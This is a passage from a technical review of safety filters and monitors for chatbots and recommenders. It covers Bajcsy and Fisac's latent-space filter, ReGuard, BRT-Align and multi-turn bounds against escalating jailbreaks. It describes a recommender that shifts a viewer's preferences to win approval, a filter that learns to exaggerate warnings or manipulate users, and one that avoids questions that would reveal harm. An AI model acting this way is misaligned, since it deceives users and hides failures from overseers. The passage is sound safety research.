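| For everyone | Rules that designers build in on society's behalf | Common sense that a model has learned from human text |
| For one person | The user's direct feedback | Needs that the system infers from the user's behaviour |

A system that changes preferences can influence the two individual sources, which makes them less reliable than rules for everyone. The viewer at p = −0.3 would probably object to being shown a lot of heated videos, but after fifty of them the same viewer may well approve and will behave accordingly. If approval afterwards is enough, a recommender can pass the test by changing the viewer's preferences until they approve. Rules for everyone avoid this problem, but they can't take account of what a particular person would have wanted.

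A user could also set a limit in advance, with a waiting period before any change to it takes effect. In the example, a steady mix with 35% heated videos keeps the average preference at −0.3, where this viewer started. A limit on the mix is much easier to enforce than a limit on the preference, because the recommender's records show what it displayed. One could prove that the software always stays within the limit without any model of the viewer. But that proof would cover only which videos are shown, and whether they change the viewer's preferences would again depend on the number 0.1.

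## Safety filters for language models that interact with people

A limit on the mix of videos is easy to enforce because a recommender chooses from a list. A chatbot is harder to constrain because it can write any sentence, and the harm may come several steps later. In an example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. The child may then take a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. A reply that specified a microwave-safe bowl would have prevented this. The situation is similar to the car that has not crashed yet, and Bajcsy and Fisac propose the same remedy, a safety filter that checks each reply before the user sees it.

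### A game between a chatbot and its user

Their model has three states that change together. The world state includes the bowl's material and whether the microwave is on. The human state consists of the child's beliefs and intentions. The chatbot's latent state z is a neural network's numerical summary of the interaction so far. In each round, the chatbot takes an action a, such as a reply or an online purchase. The person takes an action h, which may be a message or something outside the conversation, such as pressing the microwave's start button. The chatbot may also receive an observation o, for instance from a web search. The latent state then follows the rule

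z(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t), h(t), o(t))

The developer has the network and can compute f, but nobody has the rules for the world and the person, so the safety analysis stays entirely in the latent space. The real failure set contains the combinations of world and person in which a critical need goes unmet, for example when the child has a burn. The filter instead uses an inferred failure set, which contains every latent state the system classifies as a possible failure. The margin ℓ(z) measures how far z is from that set.

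The safety value function has the same form as for the car, with the person in the role of the disturbance:

V(z) = max over reply policies, min over human behaviour, of the smallest ℓ(z(t)) for t ≥ 0

The person may take any action within the predictive action bound. As before, the maximal safe set consists of the states with V ≥ 0.

Whether "take a bowl" is a safe reply depends on that bound. If the bound requires the child to report back after each step and heed warnings, the reply passes, because the chatbot can still ask about the material before the bowl goes into the microwave. If the bound allows the child to start the microwave without writing again, a later warning may come too late, so the first reply has to include it. With a wide bound, the chatbot therefore attaches warnings to nearly everything.

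### Who decides what counts as harm

Bajcsy and Fisac name four sources for the failure set: rules for everyone, common sense, a user's direct feedback, and needs that the system infers from a user's behaviour. Designers can write down rules and train a model to recognise replies that break them. Direct feedback is needed for something like a severe allergy, which the chatbot cannot learn of any other way. The system would have to infer the needs of a user who never mentions a past trauma but reacts badly whenever a certain topic comes up.

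Researchers tried using GPT-4 as a source of common sense about hazards. From a photograph, it identified a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard, and it called another bowl generally fine if it was microwave-safe. They then gave it a conversation in which an assistant explains how to make popcorn in a covered bowl, and asked whether the user might have come to harm. GPT-4 listed an unsuitable bowl, trapped steam and too long a cooking time as possible causes.

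These answers are sensible, though Bajcsy and Fisac call the evidence anecdotal. But harm is possible after almost any conversation about cooking. If the inferred failure set contains every state in which harm is possible, it contains nearly every state, and the filter has no safe reply. If it contains only states in which harm is likely, someone has to choose a threshold of likelihood, and the theory does not account for any risk below it.

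Newer filters for robots let the user change the failure set during operation. *AnySafe* (2025) defines failure by whether a state's similarity in the latent space passes a calibrated threshold. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes its constraint from an instruction in ordinary language, so developers do not have to train a new filter for each rule. Both rely on learned value functions, and neither proves that the region it avoids is the one the user meant.

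### What the theorem requires

Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem that if the monitor classifies the starting state as safe under the fallback policy, the latent state never enters the inferred failure set. This holds for any chatbot behind the filter and any human behaviour within the bound. They give no proof, but the induction used for classical safety filters also works here if the monitor is exact.

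The first premise is that the monitor is accurate. It must predict whether the fallback would succeed against every allowed behaviour for an unlimited time. A short formula does this for the braking car. For a conversation, the monitor is a learned function of a very large latent state, and no one has bounded its error. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest adding statistical tests, and expect learned systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

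There is also a problem in the equation they give for computing V. The definition of V takes the worst case over human behaviour and the smallest margin over time, but the equation averages over the next observation:

V(z) = max over a, min over h, of min{ ℓ(z), average over o of V(f(z, a, h, o)) }

Suppose a reply has a 90% chance of leading to a state with value 1 and a 10% chance of leading to a state with value −5. The average is 0.4, so the filter passes the reply, even though the second state is unsafe by the filter's own criterion. If the chatbot sends twenty such replies, the chance of at least one bad outcome is 88%. A positive average therefore cannot support the theorem's claim that the conversation stays safe at all times.

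One repair is to treat the observation as another disturbance and take the minimum over o. This restores the claim but shrinks the safe set. Another is to redefine V as the probability of staying safe, which makes the average correct but turns the theorem into a statement about probability. Without either change, the equation is correct only when each pair of actions has a single possible observation.

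### Facts that the latent state leaves out

The filter can only use what the latent state contains. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot arm that holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72 °C. With both an infrared and an ordinary camera, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it failed in 85% of trials, because the images reveal little about temperature.

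In a second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice. An ordinary camera shows a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle is full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the model without a touch sensor had assigned a spill a probability below 20%. Kim and colleagues improved both filters, but the filters also intervened unnecessarily more often. For the wax, they trained the model with infrared images and ran it with only the ordinary camera, which improved its measured performance. For the rice, they used conformal calibration to set the threshold at which the filter intervenes. This gives a statistical bound on the probability that the filter accepts an action that leads to a failure, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data. The child's bowl poses the same problem as the bottle, since the conversation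 may never mention what the bowl is made of, but a chatbot can ask, provided that the filter treats the missing fact as a reason to do so.

Information can also be lost after the sensor picks it up. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze with one randomly placed block. The camera images showed the block, but the network that summarised them had learned mainly to predict what comes next, and its summary omitted the block. They then made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. A filter using this summary classified both scenes the same way in every pair. A filter with a separate network, trained only on safety labels, distinguished the two scenes in 86% of the pairs.

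The filters were calibrated to a statistical bound of at most a 2% probability of accepting a hazardous push. The filter that could not detect the block met this bound in testing because most hazards in the data were walls. But it accepted 15% of the pushes that were hazardous because of the block, compared with 3% for the filter with the separate network. It also refused 30% of the safe pushes, compared with 16% for the other filter. A filter can therefore meet an overall bound and still fail much more often on one category of harm. For example, a chatbot's filter might stop 98% of harmful replies but let through many of those that are harmful only because of an allergy the user mentioned an hour earlier.

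Mootz and colleagues also prove that if a filter has to treat similar latent states and actions alike, it can reject every unsafe action in the data only by also rejecting the safe ones in the same groups. This would have meant rejecting at least 96% of the safe pushes with the first network and about 45% with the separate one.

The information a filter lacks in a conversation is often an earlier message. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which each message passes the filter on its own but the exchange becomes unsafe. Its benchmark pairs these conversations with harmless ones that also have eight user messages, so a filter cannot succeed by counting turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), open-source models gave safe responses 85% to 100% of the time at the first turn, but this did not reliably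 predict their later behaviour.

### Harm that the filter never registers

The theorem guarantees the person's safety only if every real harm puts the latent state into the inferred failure set. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot may write something racist and not detect the effect on the reader. The effect may also come after the conversation ends.

A classifier that reacts only to evidence of harm can also lead the filter to avoid questions that might reveal harm. If the model asks the child whether the bowl sparked, the answer could move the latent state into the failure set. Changing the subject would not, so a fallback that maximises V would avoid the question. Counting every possible harm as a failure removes this incentive, but the filter would then block almost everything again.

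The last premise is that people stay within the bound. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest constructing the bound from varied human replies, including hostile ones, generated by a language model. If 1,000 sampled replies contain nothing dangerous, one can say with 95% confidence that the language model would produce a dangerous reply less than 0.3% of the time, but this does not measure how often a real user would. Bajcsy and Fisac also want systems to stay safe under any conceivable human behaviour, but a bound that wide would leave the maximal safe set empty.

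### ReGuard: a filter that learned from consequences

ReGuard, the filter that Pandya and colleagues built, is a small language model with one billion parameters (Llama-3.2-1B). A language model normally scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) by how likely it is. ReGuard's scores instead represent safety, estimating the smallest margin that the system can still secure if it outputs that token now. The fallback picks the token with the highest score, and the monitor classifies a proposed action by the sign of its score, so one network serves as both.

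Pandya and colleagues trained the filter by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using a discounted safety Bellman equation. The safety margin comes from outcomes in the simulated world, such as the distance to an obstacle, rather than from a judgement of the text. Because the model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, they allowed only tokens to which the original model assigned a reasonably high probability, to keep the training from producing gibberish.

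In the driving test, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and the language model chooses left, right or straight based on a written description of the scene. For comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained a filter that receives the car's true position and heading. For the results in the table, each system steers the whole way by itself.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
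| Filter with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard performs nearly as well as the filter that is given the true state, though it took 66 hours to train instead of one hour. The general-purpose models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025 and were not trained for this task, so the table does not show what a current model could do.

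The monitor was less reliable than these results suggest. It flagged only 56% of the actions that led to states from which ReGuard's fallback could not recover. Because it passed the rest, the theorem's first premise does not hold.

The experiments are good evidence for looking more than one step ahead. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a monitor that predicts only whether the next action causes a collision and, if so, stops the simulation. This monitor had the fewest failures, but it did not help the car reach the goal, and a real car at speed has no equivalent of ending the simulation. Adding a recovery policy to the monitor barely improved the success rate, even though one of the policies tried reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it steered from the start. The one-step monitor raised the alarm when recovery was no longer possible, like a monitor for the braking car that reacts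 only when the next control step would cause a collision.

In the shopping test, an agent has to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts, and so did GPT-4o without any special training. ReGuard's base model succeeded with 5. With so few carts, 7 out of 8 is compatible with a true success rate from 47% to 99.7%.

### Advice to a simulated driver

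In a third test, ReGuard writes advice in full sentences for a human driver simulated by another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which decides what to do. Pandya and colleagues also tested a version of this driver that follows advice only if it sounds urgent.

| Driver | Adviser | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary | ReGuard, when its monitor intervenes | 64.2% | 25.4% |
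| Ordinary | Untrained Llama-3.2-1B, at every step | 82.4% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | ReGuard, at every step | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | None | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | ReGuard, when its monitor intervenes | 41.6% | 57.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | Untrained Llama-3.2-1B, at every step | 42.9% | 56.7% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | ReGuard, at every step | 53.3% | 46.5% |

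As a filter, ReGuard raised the ordinary driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2% and intervened in 62% of the steps. But its prompt contained the correct action, supplied by the filter that had access to the true state. The test therefore measures how well ReGuard phrases advice, not whether it can work out what the driver should do. When the untrained model was also given the correct action, it did almost as well for the ordinary driver. Training mattered more for the driver who heeds only urgent advice.

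For that driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. The warning was justified in this case, but the training rewards any wording that leads to a safe outcome, including exaggeration, and the failure set does not include misleading the driver. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that others could misuse methods like theirs to manipulate users. A filter could also learn to manipulate users to keep them safe, unless its designers count deception as a failure.

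Pandya and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee. Their results are improvements measured in simulators that supply the true outcome of every action, and they note that many applications have no such simulator. A simulator for conversations that affect someone's health or beliefs would need a good model of the person, which is the component that was already missing.

### Text generation as a dynamical system

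A method called BRT-Align applies reachability to a single reply, with no user in the loop after the prompt. In Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, each time step is one token, and the failure set consists of offensive text. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets gives the probability c that the text so far is offensive, and the margin is

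ℓ = 0.5 − c

The value V of a state is the smallest margin reached from the current token to the end of the reply. Karnik and Bansal trained one version of a small network to predict V using the discounted recursion, and another using only the classifier's output on the finished reply.

The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted V is zero or less. For Llama2-7b, the version with the recursion recognised 98.5% of the offensive replies and passed 75% of the others. About 14% of this model's replies on the main test set are offensive, so 1,000 prompts would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones. Two earlier methods did worse, as one flagged nearly every reply and the other almost none.

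The alarms come early in the reply, on average between the 7th and 12th token, depending on the language model. These positions are counted from the start of the reply, so they don't measure how far the alarm precedes the first offensive word, although Karnik and Bansal describe this as a warning 7 to 10 tokens in advance.

The program steers the reply by trying random changes to the latent state within a certain radius and keeping the one with the highest predicted V. The table shows the share of inoffensive replies for the version with the recursion.

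| Language model | Prompts that led to offensive replies: steered | All prompts: unsteered | All prompts: steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The effect over all prompts is small for models that are already well behaved, despite the impressive figures in the first column. If steering had repaired 67% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive replies and changed nothing else, the total would have risen to about 99.4%. Either steering also spoils some replies that were fine, or the two tests are not quite comparable (the test on all prompts used a single random seed).

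The method uses the same classifier to define failure, train the value function and evaluate the results, so a reply that the classifier wrongly passes counts as a success. Steering can also be crude. For Qwen2-1.5B, the radius of the random changes is 100, while the longest latent state measured has a length of 80, so the program can replace the state entirely. One steered reply includes an invitation to imagine being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which is inoffensive but not very useful.

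### Two simplifications and what they cost

Karnik and Bansal assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Each prompt then has exactly one continuation, so V is a single number. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so each state has a huge number of possible futures. If each of 200 tokens had a 0.1% chance of turning the reply towards something offensive, about 18% of replies would take such a turn, while the greedy reply might never do so. Taking the worst case over all tokens would not help, because almost every token has some probability and nearly every state would count as unsafe. The remaining option is to estimate the probability of failure, which requires sampling many replies from each state.

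The second simplification concerns the state. A language model computes each new token from stored numbers for all earlier tokens, but BRT-Align keeps only the numbers that one middle layer computes for the latest token. These numbers partly reflect the earlier text, but they do not determine what comes next. Two replies could have nearly the same numbers at one point and continue differently, and the filter would treat them alike, as it did the maze scenes with and without a block in the way.

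V also describes only what happens without intervention. An alarm means that the unsteered reply would probably become offensive, but it does not establish that some change within the radius can still prevent this. BRT-Align therefore shows measured improvements in detection and steering but does not bound the remaining failures.

### Later filters

*BarrierSteer* (2026) treats safety classifiers on a language model's hidden states as control barrier functions and steers the states towards the region the classifiers mark as safe. In one experiment, replacing its neural barriers with linear ones more than tripled the rate of harmful output. The improvement in safety has been measured but not proven, because no verifier has checked the barrier condition over all hidden states.

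NBF-LLM, by Hu and colleagues, filters whole conversations. *TRACE* (2026) describes it as a learned barrier function that takes a numerical summary of the dialogue and blocks a turn if it predicts that the conversation would become unsafe. The function was trained on about 4,000 conversations in which four automated attack methods tried to get harmful answers from GPT-3.5, so it implicitly models the user as an attacker with one of four strategies. A lonely or confused user, who intends no harm but may be harmed, behaves differently. Like the other learned barriers, NBF-LLM comes without a proof.

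### Guarantees over several turns

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) look for a lower bound on the probability that a conversation stays safe for k turns against an adversary who reacts to each reply. If every turn is safe with probability at least p, a k-turn conversation is safe with probability at least p^k. For p = 0.95, this bound is about 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty.

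To improve on this, they sort conversations into four groups by the similarity of their numerical summaries. They estimate how likely a conversation is to stay safe within each group and when it moves between groups, then find the sequence of groups in which it is least likely to stay safe. The table compares the resulting bounds with the share of conversations that stayed safe in 100 trials of Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates.

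| Language model | Turns | Lower bound | Measured under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 28% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | 36% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20 | 2% | 22% |

The formal guarantee covers an adversary who can change up to five characters in each of a series of given messages. It does not cover Crescendo or a person who writes a new message, so the agreement between the two columns is only an observation.

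Another weakness is that the theorem requires worst cases over all states in a group, but Liu and colleagues estimate them from 100 samples per group. They define β as a probability that a safe conversation stays safe and keeps most of its margin, whatever the adversary does. β can't be larger than p, the worst-case probability of staying safe, because keeping the margin is an additional condition. Yet for LLaMA-2 they use β = 0.79 and p = 0.78, so at least one of these is not a true worst case. The theorem's guarantee holds only if its inputs are true worst cases, so the reported gain over simple multiplication (36% instead of 29% after five turns) is a statistical estimate rather than a proven result.

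*Lumos* (2025) makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. It describes a set of possible conversations, draws 1,000 at random, has a judge model check every reply, and calculates a bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. If all 1,000 were safe, the bound would be below 0.4%. In one example, a conversation consists of three related questions from a set of seven, and a variant picks the next question based on whether the language model complied with the last one. The bound applies only to the conversations described, and in the basic version of this example the seven questions can form just 22 sequences.

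*BEAVER* (2025) computes bounds for an individual prompt that hold with certainty, given the language model and a formal test for bad output. These bounds can show danger as well as safety. Its claims about whole collections of prompts are statistical. From 300 prompts per task, it establishes with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a privacy test are risky for each of five models.

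None of this yet covers a person who changes during the conversation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives rare harmful answers to single prompts, and notes that extending the method to several turns requires a model of how the user responds. Using real conversations would make such a model unnecessary, but showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a million causes harm would require about three million conversations without a harmful one, and a reliable way to find out how each person fared afterwards.
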